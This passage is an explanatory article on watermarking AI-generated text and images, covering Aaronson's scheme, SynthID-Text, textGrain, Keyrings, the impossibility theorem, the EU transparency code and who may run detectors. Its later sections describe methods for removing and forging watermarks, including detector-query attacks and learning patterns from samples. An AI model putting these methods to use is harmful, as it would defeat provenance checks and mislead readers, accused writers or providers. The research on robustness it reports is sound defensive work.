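|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

"Windy" wins, although it was the least likely of the three, because the key gave it a high number. With a different key, "grey" might have won. Over all possible keys, "grey" wins exactly half the time, "overcast" three times in ten and "windy" twice in ten.

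To see why, imagine that each word has an alarm clock, and that the first clock to ring decides the word. Each clock rings after a random wait of −ln(*r*)/*p*, which is shorter on average for likelier words. The word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*) has the shortest wait, and the chance that its clock rings first is exactly *p*. Statisticians call an equivalent procedure the Gumbel-max trick, after the type of random noise it adds to the logarithms of the probabilities before choosing the largest.

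The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text, without using the model's probabilities, and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which is large when *r* is close to 1. For unmarked text, the average is 1 per token. For marked text, it is 1.5 when the model had two equally likely options and about 2.1 when it had four. When only one token was possible, the average is still 1, so that token doesn't help distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

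In a passage of 200 tokens, unmarked text has a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If all 200 tokens were choices between two equally likely words, marked text would average 300, which is seven standard deviations higher. If only 40 were such choices, marked text would average 220, and unmarked text scores that high by chance fairly often. A marked passage of 1,000 tokens with the same proportion of these choices would be much easier to distinguish, because it would average 100 above the unmarked total, with a standard deviation of 32.

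In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls giving many talks about the scheme, including one at Anthropic, but never publishing a paper. By the time he started writing one, others had absorbed the idea and moved on. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the scheme at OpenAI, but its leaders decided against deploying it. By Aaronson's account, they worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that didn't mark its text. A secret method would have done little to relieve that worry, which was about how people would react to knowing the watermark existed.

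A technical drawback of the scheme is that the key and the preceding tokens determine every token the model chooses, so a user who repeats a prompt may get an identical answer. This makes the model less useful for anyone who wants several ideas, and it lets an observer without the key suspect that the model isn't using ordinary random sampling.

### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a close relative of Aaronson's scheme, in *Nature*, in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini models. It chooses each word by a knockout tournament. With two rounds, a tournament could go as follows:

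1. The software makes four ordinary draws from the model's probabilities and gets "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "grey" again. A word can enter more than once, and likelier words tend to.
2. The key and the preceding tokens assign each word a bit for the first round, 0 or 1. Here "grey" gets 0, while "overcast" and "windy" get 1.
3. The software pairs the four entries and keeps the word with the higher bit from each pair. "Overcast" beats "grey", and "windy" beats the other "grey". In a tie, a coin toss would decide.
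4. The key assigns new bits for the second round. "Overcast" gets 1 and "windy" gets 0, so the model writes "overcast".

The winning word tends to have more 1s than a word chosen without the key. A detector recomputes the bits for every token and averages them over all rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and 0.625 for text marked using a single round between two equally likely words.

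The published configuration has 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament of that size would take over a billion draws for each word, so Google's software directly calculates how each round changes the probabilities, which gives the same result. Each round slightly increases the key's influence on the choice of word, and after 30 rounds the key usually comes close to determining it.

The tournament does not favour likely or unlikely words on average. The table compares the three schemes when the choice is between a word with a probability of 90 percent and one with 10 percent. It shows the likelier word's chance of being chosen when the key favours it and when the key favours the other word.

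| Scheme | Key helps the likelier word | Key helps the other word | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 98.5% | 55% | 77% |
| Tournament, one round | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With green lists and tournaments, keys that raise the probability of the likelier word are as common as keys that raise that of the less likely word, though some keys treat both alike. In Aaronson's scheme, nine keys in ten raise the probability of the likelier word. Researchers call a scheme distortion-free if a word's probability, averaged over keys, equals the model's own probability for it. Tournaments and Aaronson's scheme both meet this definition.

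Google DeepMind also released a code repository, *SynthID Text*, which includes software for watermarking text generated by open models and three methods of scoring text for the watermark. One takes the mean of the bits, another gives some rounds more weight, and the third uses a Bayesian model to estimate how likely it is that the text is watermarked. Outsiders can try the software with their own keys, but they can't use it to check whether Gemini wrote a given essay, because Google keeps Gemini's keys secret.

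### Undetectable watermarks

A distortion-free mark looks ordinary in a single draw, but may still show up when someone compares many answers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. Imagine a tester who can send prompts either to the ordinary model or to the marked one, without knowing which. The tester may choose each prompt after studying the earlier answers, and finally has to say which model it was. A watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient testing program *D*,

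|Pr[*D* answers "marked" to the marked model] − Pr[*D* answers "marked" to the ordinary model]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ (lambda) is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key in bits. The term negl(λ) is an amount that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ as λ grows. A moderately long key makes this amount tiny, so in practice a tester could do no better than guess.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove that if one-way functions exist, so does a watermark that is infeasible to detect without the secret key. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of modern cryptography depends on them, and they can be used to build keyed functions whose output looks random. A program that could detect the watermark without the key could also distinguish the output of such a keyed function from true randomness,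 which would contradict the assumption.

Their construction is designed to avoid reusing the same numbers when a prompt is repeated. The software treats the text as a series of binary choices and generates the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness. Once the opening is unpredictable enough, the software feeds it and the key into the keyed function and uses the resulting numbers for the remaining choices. Two answers to the same prompt will almost certainly open differently, so they use different numbers from then on. The detector has the key but no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible place.

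Christ, Gunn and Zamir measure how unpredictable an answer was by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the words it chose. A choice between two equally likely words adds one bit, while a word with a probability of 99.9 percent adds about 0.0014 bits. An opening with 128 bits of empirical entropy therefore needs 128 of the even choices or almost 90,000 of the near-certain words.

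Any watermark of this kind needs some randomness in the model's output. If a user asks a model to recite the alphabet, there is only one right answer. A marked model that gives this answer produces the same text as an unmarked one, so no detector can tell them apart, and any other answer would show the user that the model is marked. Christ, Gunn and Zamir therefore promise detection only if some unbroken stretch of the text has enough empirical entropy. They argue that most long texts will have enough, because entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, while the amount their detector requires grows roughly with the square root of length.

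Researchers disagree somewhat about how much room ordinary text leaves for a watermark. Tsur, Long and colleagues, in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, found that in over 90 percent of cases a model gives a single token more than half the probability. Anthropic expects code to contain less of its watermark than other text, because code often has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose variable names and spacing and write either *a* + *b* or *b* + *a*. A long program may well contain enough of these choices to carry a watermark even if a ten-line function doesn't.

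The proof of undetectability applies to a mathematical procedure and assumes that the key stays secret. It does not cover careless key storage or software errors by a company. Rewording the text can still remove the watermark.

### What the companies have published

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the method is a version of SynthID-Text, in which the key and "a few words that come before" determine each word choice. It adds that the watermark cannot influence the choice when only one word is right, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

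Raschka's explanation uses four preceding words, but Anthropic has not said how many its watermark uses. It also hasn't published the number of rounds or explained how its version differs from Google's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says more detailed technical guidance will follow. Anthropic's assurance that readers won't be able to distinguish marked text is weaker than the property Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined, which must hold against a computer that can compare any feasible number of answers.

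Naming the method was still useful because it let readers tell which criticisms and trials applied to Claude's watermark, which they could not have done if Anthropic had kept the method secret. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, criticized the watermark for making Claude's writing worse. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how models choose words. A commenter on Aaronson's post offered the kinder explanation that Gruber had linked to a demonstration that used green lists, which do change a model's probabilities, and that his objection would have been partly valid for those. As evidence about the method Claude does use, Anthropic cites Google's trial on live Gemini traffic, which found no significant difference in users' ratings.

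OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with a method called textGrain, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* together with a technical report by Xiang Li, Garrett Wen and colleagues. It deals with the problem of identical answers by limiting how much of the model's freedom the key can use up. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out the procedure:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random scores. The table has a row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
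2. For each column, the software shifts probability towards blocks with high scores. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability the model gave it.
3. The software selects a column, draws a block with the shifted probabilities, and draws a token from the block in the model's own proportions.

The detector looks up the score for each token's block and column, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results as in Aaronson's scheme.

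The entropy budget sets the limit in the second step. The entropy *H*(*P*) = −Σ*P* log *P* measures how open the model's choice is before the key influences it, and the shift may use at most a share β of that entropy. If β is 0, the key has no influence and there is no mark. Raising β strengthens the mark up to a point, after which the model's certainty and the number of columns limit its strength.

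Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for China Science Daily, reports a simplified example from Xiang Li. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the average across keys stays at 50 percent. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key uses up about 12 percent of the entropy, which a budget of β = 0.12 would just allow. Aaronson's scheme would have used all of it. Li adds that the budget OpenAI tuned for English would need adjusting for Chinese.

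The drawback of this freedom is that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when the text is predictable, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove. Let *n* be the number of tokens, ε (epsilon) the share of them that still carry the mark after editing, and Δ (delta) the probability that the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, detection requires *n*ε²Δ² to be large for textGrain, but only *n*ε²Δ for Aaronson's scheme. In an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, Δ would have to be well above 1 in 100 for textGrain and well above 1 in 10,000 for Aaronson's scheme. These limits are for very long texts, so they give little information about a particular essay.

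In the same paper, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the fixed number of columns. They construct a toy scheme that uses up just as much entropy but remains detectable where textGrain does not, and they propose a more efficient detector that works from the same token scores. They may not be complete outsiders, since they work at the University of Pennsylvania, where Li is a postdoctoral researcher, but they needed only the method for their analysis, not OpenAI's key. They released the analysis within weeks of the announcement, and OpenAI could use their detector without changing how it marks text.

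Unlike Google, OpenAI has not yet released its code. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reported in October that the company planned to open-source the technology and add details to its report in the coming weeks. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a public release. Mistral nevertheless included textGrain in a comparison published on 2 December, so its engineers either had access to the code or rebuilt the method from the report.

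Mistral's own watermark, Keyrings, returns to the Gumbel-max trick but has a different way of avoiding identical answers. The company holds several sets of keys, called keyrings, and its software secretly picks one at random for each request. A user who repeats a prompt will usually get a different keyring and therefore a different answer. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings. Adding keyrings makes answers more varied but detection harder, because when the keyring used is unknown, the detector has to consider them all, and each one is another chance of a false match.

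Mistral can also mix the keyed numbers with private random noise, which adds variety but slightly weakens the mark. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, describes a similar mixture. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, reports a *p*-value, the probability that unmarked text would fit the keys at least as well. Its formula overstates this probability if anything, so an error should favour the accused writer. Mistral checked the proofs of the method's guarantees by computer, using the proof language Lean.

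In Mistral's tests on 256-token passages, TextOrca detected 91 to 95 percent of marked passages at a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain at a similar loss of variety. OpenAI had reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. Each company designed the tests in which its own method did well. Researchers can find out which method works best by running the published methods side by side with their own keys.

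Outsiders can't check in the same way how a company uses its real keys. Keyrings shows that a provider can switch keys from one request to the next without readers noticing. A provider could also give each customer a separate key, and the text would look no different to anyone else. Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user. The published method doesn't contradict this, but outsiders can't confirm it without access to the keys or the servers that use them.

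## How much protection secrecy gives against removal and forgery

Google, OpenAI and Mistral have published their watermarking methods, so an attacker can study everything except the keys. Publication probably does not make watermarks much easier to remove. Forgery depends more on the key, although an attacker with a large collection of marked outputs can infer part of the pattern that the key determines.

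### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain specified changes, such as the replacement of a few words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

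- The attacker can check quality, meaning that they can tell whether an altered text or image is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can perturb the content, meaning that they can make random changes that preserve its quality at least some of the time. A long series of these changes must be able to lead to practically any other good response, in a feasible number of steps.

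The attacker repeatedly makes random changes to the response and rejects any that lower its quality. Suppose the response is an essay and the detector has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Because the provider chose its key at random, the detector has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging an essay that has no connection to the key. After enough changes, the attacker's essay barely depends on the original, so the detector is about as unlikely to flag it as to flag an unrelated essay.

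The argument holds when the key and the method are both secret, because the attacker uses neither. A provider could make detection harder to evade by setting its detector to classify more essays as marked, but it would then wrongly accuse more people who wrote their own essays.

The final essay can differ in meaning from the original, as long as it "would get the same grade". That suits a student, but somebody who needs to keep particular claims and quotations has fewer acceptable responses to move among, so the theorem's conditions are harder to meet.

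The assumption about checking quality is fairly safe. Judging an essay is usually no harder than writing one, and an attacker can ask the watermarked model for a grade. The perturbation assumption is easier to dispute, and Zhang and colleagues call it "more subtle". It fails for prompts with only one right answer, but nobody can watermark the responses to those anyway. It may also fail when small changes can't turn one good response into another. In a long computer program, for instance, changing one part may break everything until the programmer has changed several others. Zhang and colleagues answer that a perturbation can be larger than a word or two, and that responses the model would almost never write don't matter. This meets part of the objection, but the theorem still assumes, without proof for real documents, that the attacker can get from one good response to another in reasonable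 time.

They also tried a version of the attack on three text watermarks, without the keys. For the green-list watermark, the average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, a score that about one in 19 unmarked passages would reach by chance. GPT-4 rated the attacked texts against the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average of −0.09 favored the originals only slightly.

Weak watermarks remain possible, and Zhang and colleagues think they are useful for keeping AI text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient. Neither purpose requires a watermark that withstands a determined attacker.

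### The "Erasing the Invisible" contest

In a 2024 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, entrants had to remove invisible watermarks from AI-generated images while preserving image quality. Entrants in the black-box track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the beige-box track knew which method had marked each image but not its settings. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions, and that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89 percent of images on average.

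The same team won both tracks. The final leaderboards, which Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, give the share of images in which the detector still found a mark:

| Place | Method undisclosed | Method disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Second | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Third | 8.7% | 12.7% |

Each track had 300 images, so the winners failed to remove the mark from 13 images when they didn't know the method and from 11 when they did. A difference of two images could easily be chance. Their images also lost slightly more quality in the track that disclosed the method.

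This is the most direct comparison for images, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the beige-box track used two watermarking methods and the black-box track used a wider variety. If the two disclosed methods were more robust, knowing them may have helped attackers more than the scores suggest. A better test would give the same images to two groups and tell only one the method.

Entrants in the black-box track also had advantages that a real attacker may lack. They could submit their images up to five times a day and see the score, which is a limited form of access to the detector. Although the organisers had withheld the names of the watermarking methods, entrants could also partly sort the images by kind of watermark, because some methods left recognisable traces. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* concludes that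 most of the contest's eight watermarking pipelines weren't robust enough against the top teams.

### Removing marks from text

*Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2025) tests how much a published watermarking method helps an attacker. The attacker knew the method but not the key, and had no access to the provider's model. The attack evaded detection more than 96 percent of the time for all four text watermarks tested, with little effect on text quality and for less than $10 of computing.

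Hiding the method may help less than this suggests, because an attack prepared for one of these watermarks worked about as well on another. An attacker facing a secret method could therefore have practised on a published one. All four watermarks adjust the choice of individual words, so a secret method of a very different kind might last longer, but according to the university's article, companies should assume that their algorithm will leak. Nils Lukas, one of the researchers, still sees a future for watermarks, which he considers immature rather than useless.

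Attackers may be able to remove a watermark without even knowing the method behind it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested ordinary paraphrasing on texts whose watermarks had already been detected. Paraphrasing removed the mark from every text with a green-list watermark and from 58 of 59 texts marked with an open implementation of SynthID-Text. However, the SynthID detector had been confident about only a fifth of the marked texts before paraphrasing, so this version of the watermark was weak, and the one in Gemini may do better.

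In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with ordinary paraphrasing, which removed one green-list mark only 1 to 3 percent of the time and another 11 to 14 percent of the time. They used long answers and a strong bias towards green words, which may explain much of the gap. A stronger paraphrasing attack, developed in research on inferring watermark rules, removed the same marks 88 to 94 percent of the time. Casual users and skilled attackers can therefore have very different chances of removing a well-made watermark, and keeping the method secret might preserve that difference for a while.

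There are few independent measurements of deployed systems. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID-Image, the watermark in Google's image generators, on 20 images. It checked the results through Gemini because Google had not published the detector's code. The watermark survived one kind of removal attempt but failed badly under more advanced ones. The sample is small, but the results show that keeping the detector's code private was not enough to protect the watermark.

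For text, *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing compliance with the EU's rules, notes that Google's own evaluation of SynthID-Text found weaker detection after editing or paraphrasing. OpenAI has also reported that editing weakens detection for textGrain. The companies have therefore disclosed the weakness themselves, and someone trying to remove a mark would have guessed it anyway.

A watermark could instead be attached to the meaning of a response, so that rewording would not remove it. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proposes a scheme in which software generates several candidate responses and uses a key to choose one. With *N* independent candidates, a detector that examines one response at a time can recognise a share of marked responses equal to at most *N* times its false positive rate. For ten candidates and a false positive rate of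 1 percent, that is 10 percent. Combining many responses can make detection reliable, so the scheme is better suited to investigating a large campaign than a single essay. The impossibility theorem still applies, because it lets the attacker change the meaning.

Removing a watermark may not restore deniability, however, because an investigator may still find evidence of tampering. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that current ways of removing image watermarks leave detectable traces, whether or not the original watermark survives. A test for these traces may be a better candidate for secrecy than the watermark, since an attacker who has confirmed that the watermark is gone has little reason to keep working. Once attackers learn of the test, they can try to avoid leaving those traces as well.

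### Forging marks without the key

A detector accepts only a small set of texts as marked, so a forger has to produce a text in that set, while someone removing a mark has to change a text until it is no longer in the set. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, a forger who knows the method but has no information about the key will still succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts, and won't know which attempt succeeded without access to the detector.

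However, forgers can infer the rules of some text watermarks from a provider's outputs alone. Jovanović and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025).

Aremu and colleagues measured how well a secret key protects against forgery. Their attackers knew the method and its settings but had neither the key nor the detector. A forgery counted as successful if the text was harmful and the provider's detector accepted it. With 100 or fewer marked texts to learn from, the attackers succeeded at most 9 percent of the time. With 10,000, they succeeded 63 to 79 percent of the time, depending on how good a model they had. A secret key therefore protects well against an attacker who has few outputs, but anyone can collect thousands from a popular chatbot.

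Designers can make the pattern harder to learn by having each word choice depend on more of the preceding words, because a forger then has to observe many more combinations. But each edit also does more damage to the mark. If the pattern depends on four preceding words, changing one word also spoils the evidence from the next four. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal. They add that some cryptographic schemes, including publicly verifiable ones, resist forgery better but give up other useful properties.

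### Telling forged marks from genuine ones

A forger who has learned from samples can tell whether a word is green only if it follows a combination of words that appeared in those samples. Green words in a forged text therefore tend to cluster in common phrases. Text from the provider's own software shows much less of this pattern, because the software has the colours for every combination. Gloaguen and colleagues used this difference to build a test that measures how strongly a text's green words cluster in its common phrases.

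Genuine text can show some correlation too, because the model often has few likely options for the next word in a common phrase. In one version of the test, the provider therefore prompts its own model with the opening of the suspect text and compares the correlation in the continuation with the correlation in the suspect text.

When set to misclassify 1 percent of genuine marked texts as forged, the test caught 16 to 62 percent of forgeries at 500 tokens, 37 to 93 percent at 1,000 tokens and 91 to 100 percent at 3,000 tokens (a little over 2,000 English words). A single short post will usually be too little text, but investigators can reach 3,000 tokens by joining several texts from the same source.

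The test assumes that the key has not leaked, since a forger with the key would leave no such pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues also expect that forgers may learn to avoid leaving the pattern, and they acknowledge that publishing the test could help forgers. They published it anyway because they judged that understanding forgery better was worth the risk.

Only someone with the secret key can run the test, so a provider whose model has written something embarrassing can call the text a forgery, and outsiders can't check. An independent examiner with confidential access to the key could settle such a dispute.

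### Using several keys

Aremu and colleagues propose that a provider hold several keys, choose one at random for each response, and accept a text as genuine only if its detector finds exactly one of them. A forger who learns from a mixture of outputs will tend to reproduce several keys' patterns at once, and so fail this test. Mistral's Keyrings also picks keys at random, but to vary the answers.

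Suppose the provider has *r* keys and a forged text triggers each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

*rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1).

With four keys and a *p* of 0.8, the forger succeeds only 2.6 percent of the time, because the forgery nearly always triggers two or more keys. The forger does best when *p* is 1/*r*, which gives a 42 percent success rate with four keys. Adding keys lowers this worst-case rate only slowly, and never below about 37 percent, so the mathematical guarantee is modest. The guarantee also fails if the forger can separate the samples by key.

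The measured results were better than the guarantee. Using four keys reduced the success rate of one kind of forgery from 64–87 percent to 15–26 percent, and of another from 74–82 percent to 1–6 percent. In a small study of an image watermark, forgery success fell from 100 to 2 percent. The detector rejected about 3 percent of genuine texts. Resistance to removal did not change, as expected, because each response still carries a single ordinary mark.

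MBZUAI's *The watermark as combination lock* describes a related idea for video, in which a key selects the hidden pattern instead of every video getting the same mark.

The defence adds something else for the provider to keep secret, namely which key marked which response. Attackers who had samples labelled by key succeeded up to 65 percent of the time. Aremu and colleagues also tested attackers who had to sort the samples themselves, and varied whether they knew the watermark's settings. With 5,000 samples per key, the success rates were:

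| Watermark | Settings known | Settings unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Green list depends on nearby words | 38–45% | 0–1% |
| Same green list everywhere | 50–62% | 55–62% |

Hiding the settings appears to have stopped the forgers in one case and made no clear difference in the other. Even the favourable case is doubtful, because attackers who knew neither the settings nor the number of keys succeeded 35 percent of the time when they had only 1,000 samples per key. If having less data can help attackers that much, the near-zero success rates may reflect an unreliable way of sorting samples more than a dependable benefit of secrecy.

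A text that triggers two or more keys is evidence of forgery, but an honest user who combines passages from several responses can produce the same result. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that providers flag such a text for review and not automatically accuse anyone.

Extra keys don't protect a watermark that an attacker can copy from a single marked example, as researchers have done with one image watermark. They also don't help when someone inserts a "not" into a genuine marked answer. The detector will probably still find the provider's mark, since designers want marks to survive small edits, and the altered answer will look like something the model wrote.

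## Who is allowed to run the detector

A watermark is useful only to people who can check for it, and the company that holds the key decides who they are. It has four main options:

- Keep the detector inside the company and choose which requests to answer, much as Xerox did with its printer dots.
- Let approved experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, send content to the company's servers and receive a result.
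- Open the same service to everyone through a website.
- Publish the detector as software that anyone can run on their own computer.

If only the company can run the detector, attackers can't use it to practise evading detection, but everyone else has to trust the company's results. Approved experts can catch a company that reports results selectively, as long as it doesn't approve only experts who are friendly to it. An open service lets anyone check, and the company can still count queries and block people who send too many. Publishing the software removes that control, and for today's text watermarks it would also reveal the secret key. For text, the practical choice is therefore mostly between approved experts and an open service.

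### What attackers learn from an open detector

An attacker can query the detector to find out whether an attack has worked, and the company sees the same kind of query from an honest reader who wants to know where a text came from. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, studied how much access to the detector helps an attacker. They assumed that anyone could query it and that it returned a score, such as the *z*-score of a green-list watermark. They tested three text watermarks on two open models.

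The attacker can remove a watermark by building the answer one token at a time. At each position, the attacker takes the model's five most likely tokens, uses the detector to score the text with different candidates, and picks a likely one that keeps the score low. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, so 200 tokens with five candidates each would take at most 1,000 queries. In one example, a short biography of Alan Turing scored 5.98 with the ordinary watermark and 1.47 after the attack, far below the usual detection threshold of 4. A standard measure of fluency hardly changed.

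An attacker who can query the detector can forge a watermark without collecting thousands of watermarked outputs to learn the pattern. The attacker uses a small model on their own computer to generate candidate words for a harmful text, and keeps the ones that raise the detector's score.

An open detector probably matters more for forgery than for removal. Paraphrasing already removes many text watermarks, so an attacker would mainly use the detector to learn when to stop rewording. Being able to check still weakens deterrence, because a student without access to the detector has to hand in a reworded essay without knowing whether the watermark is gone.

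A detector that answers only yes or no reveals less than one that returns a score, though a yes or no is enough for someone removing a mark. Withholding the score makes forgery harder, because a forger who starts with unmarked text gets "no" after each of the first changes and can't tell which of them helped. But a patient forger could take a genuine marked text, edit it until the detector barely accepts it, and then test one word at a time to see which changes flip the answer.

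An attacker can edit a genuine marked answer without access to a detector. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each marked passage to make it wrong, and 94 percent of the altered passages still scored above 4 on the detector. Of the 100 they read, 92 were fluent and false. They therefore advise against using a robust watermark as the only proof that content is authentic.

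### Adding noise to the score

Pang and colleagues propose random noise as the main safeguard for open detectors. They take the idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for releasing statistics without exposing any one person's data. In a green-list passage of 200 tokens, turning one red token green raises *z* by only about 0.14, so if the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can't tell whether a single change helped.

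Pang and colleagues compute the noise from the submitted text, so the same text always gets the same score and repeating a query gives an attacker no new information. If the noise were fresh for every query, an attacker could submit the same text 100 times and average the scores, which would shrink the noise to a tenth of its original size.

The noise also makes the detector worse for honest users. Suppose marked passages score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the company accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent. Without noise, the company can set the threshold at 2.33, and the detector finds 95 percent of marked passages. Noise spreads out the scores of unmarked passages, so the threshold has to rise to 3.29, and the detector finds only 69 percent. The loss is much smaller for longer texts because they score higher. If the average score is 6, the detector still finds 97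 percent with noise.

The safeguard is aimed at forgery. Someone removing a mark only needs to see the score fall from 6 to 1.5, and noise of this size won't hide that. A forger might also submit many slightly different versions of a text and average their scores, so the company would still need to limit queries. That means recognising its users, for example by requiring accounts, which may put off a journalist who doesn't want an AI company to know what they are checking.

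### OpenAI's earlier decision

OpenAI kept its first text watermark from everyone outside the company. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from August 2024 that the watermark and a detector had been ready for about a year, and that the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text. This matches Aaronson's recollection that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about losing customers.

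OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update described the method as highly accurate and able to withstand local changes such as paraphrasing, but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. A user could also tell the model to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters, which changes the preceding tokens that the detector relies on.

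OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, and it pointed out that even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when people check large volumes of text. Both are reasons for caution about who uses the detector, but they don't explain why OpenAI gave approved researchers no access to it. Three months earlier, the company had invited research laboratories and journalism nonprofits to apply for its image classifier, a program that recognises DALL·E 3 images without relying on a watermark. It also published the classifier's error rates. The classifier recognised about 98 percent of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of images that AI had not made, but it flagged 5 to 10 percent of images from other AI models.

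OpenAI introduced a text watermark two years later, in response to European law.

### The EU transparency code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out measures for doing so. The code is voluntary, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains, but companies that sign it must carry out its mandatory measures, and market surveillance authorities monitor them. The code had around 190 signatories by August 2026, according to Anthropic. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to it.

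The legal duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

Under Measure 2.1.2, the general public must be able to use the detector if they may come across the system's output. A company can limit access to a smaller group only if effective safeguards keep the output within that group, as they might for a firm's internal tool.

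There is an exception for free-form text, meaning text that has no file around it to hold metadata, such as a chat answer or a pasted essay. Companies may restrict the detector for such text to the extent that it is less reliable and could give misleading results. They still have to admit verified experts with a legitimate need, a group that includes:

- regulators and law enforcement authorities;
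- media, fact-checkers and trusted flaggers;
- independent researchers, and educational and research organisations;
- civil society organisations.

The exception lasts only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but Measure 2.1.2 gives no date or error rate for deciding when that has happened. A company that prefers to keep its detector closed has little reason to declare that the exception has ended.

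The exception also doesn't address the problem that Pang and colleagues identified. It is justified by the risk that the detector will mislead honest users, which better detectors would reduce. Attackers could still use the results of a better detector, and those results could give them clearer feedback. The code deals with attackers mainly in Measure 2.1.3(h), which requires companies to follow cybersecurity best practice to protect access where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. That supports limiting queries and probably adding noise to the results. It is less clear whether a company could rely on the measure to keep the public out once the exception for text ends.

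Measure 2.1.1 requires detection to be free, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, researchers and the other expert groups must always get free access with no limit on the number of requests. Unlimited access lets them test a detector thoroughly, but it also makes their accounts valuable to attackers, since the query limits that protect an open service don't apply. Companies will have to watch for stolen or misused accounts.

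A company can provide its detector as a cloud service, as software or as a public specification that anyone can use to build their own. The specification suits signed metadata better than a watermark with a secret key, for which it is of little use.

Several smaller provisions protect people who use a detector or face its results. Companies must delete submitted content immediately after checking it and may not use it for unrelated purposes. On request, they must provide the result as a digitally signed file with a time stamp and a hash, a short code computed from the exact content submitted, so an accuser can't alter the text and pass off the old result as applying to the new version. A company's replacement detector must recognise older marks. A company that developed its own detector and closes without replacing it must hand the detector to the authorities in confidence.

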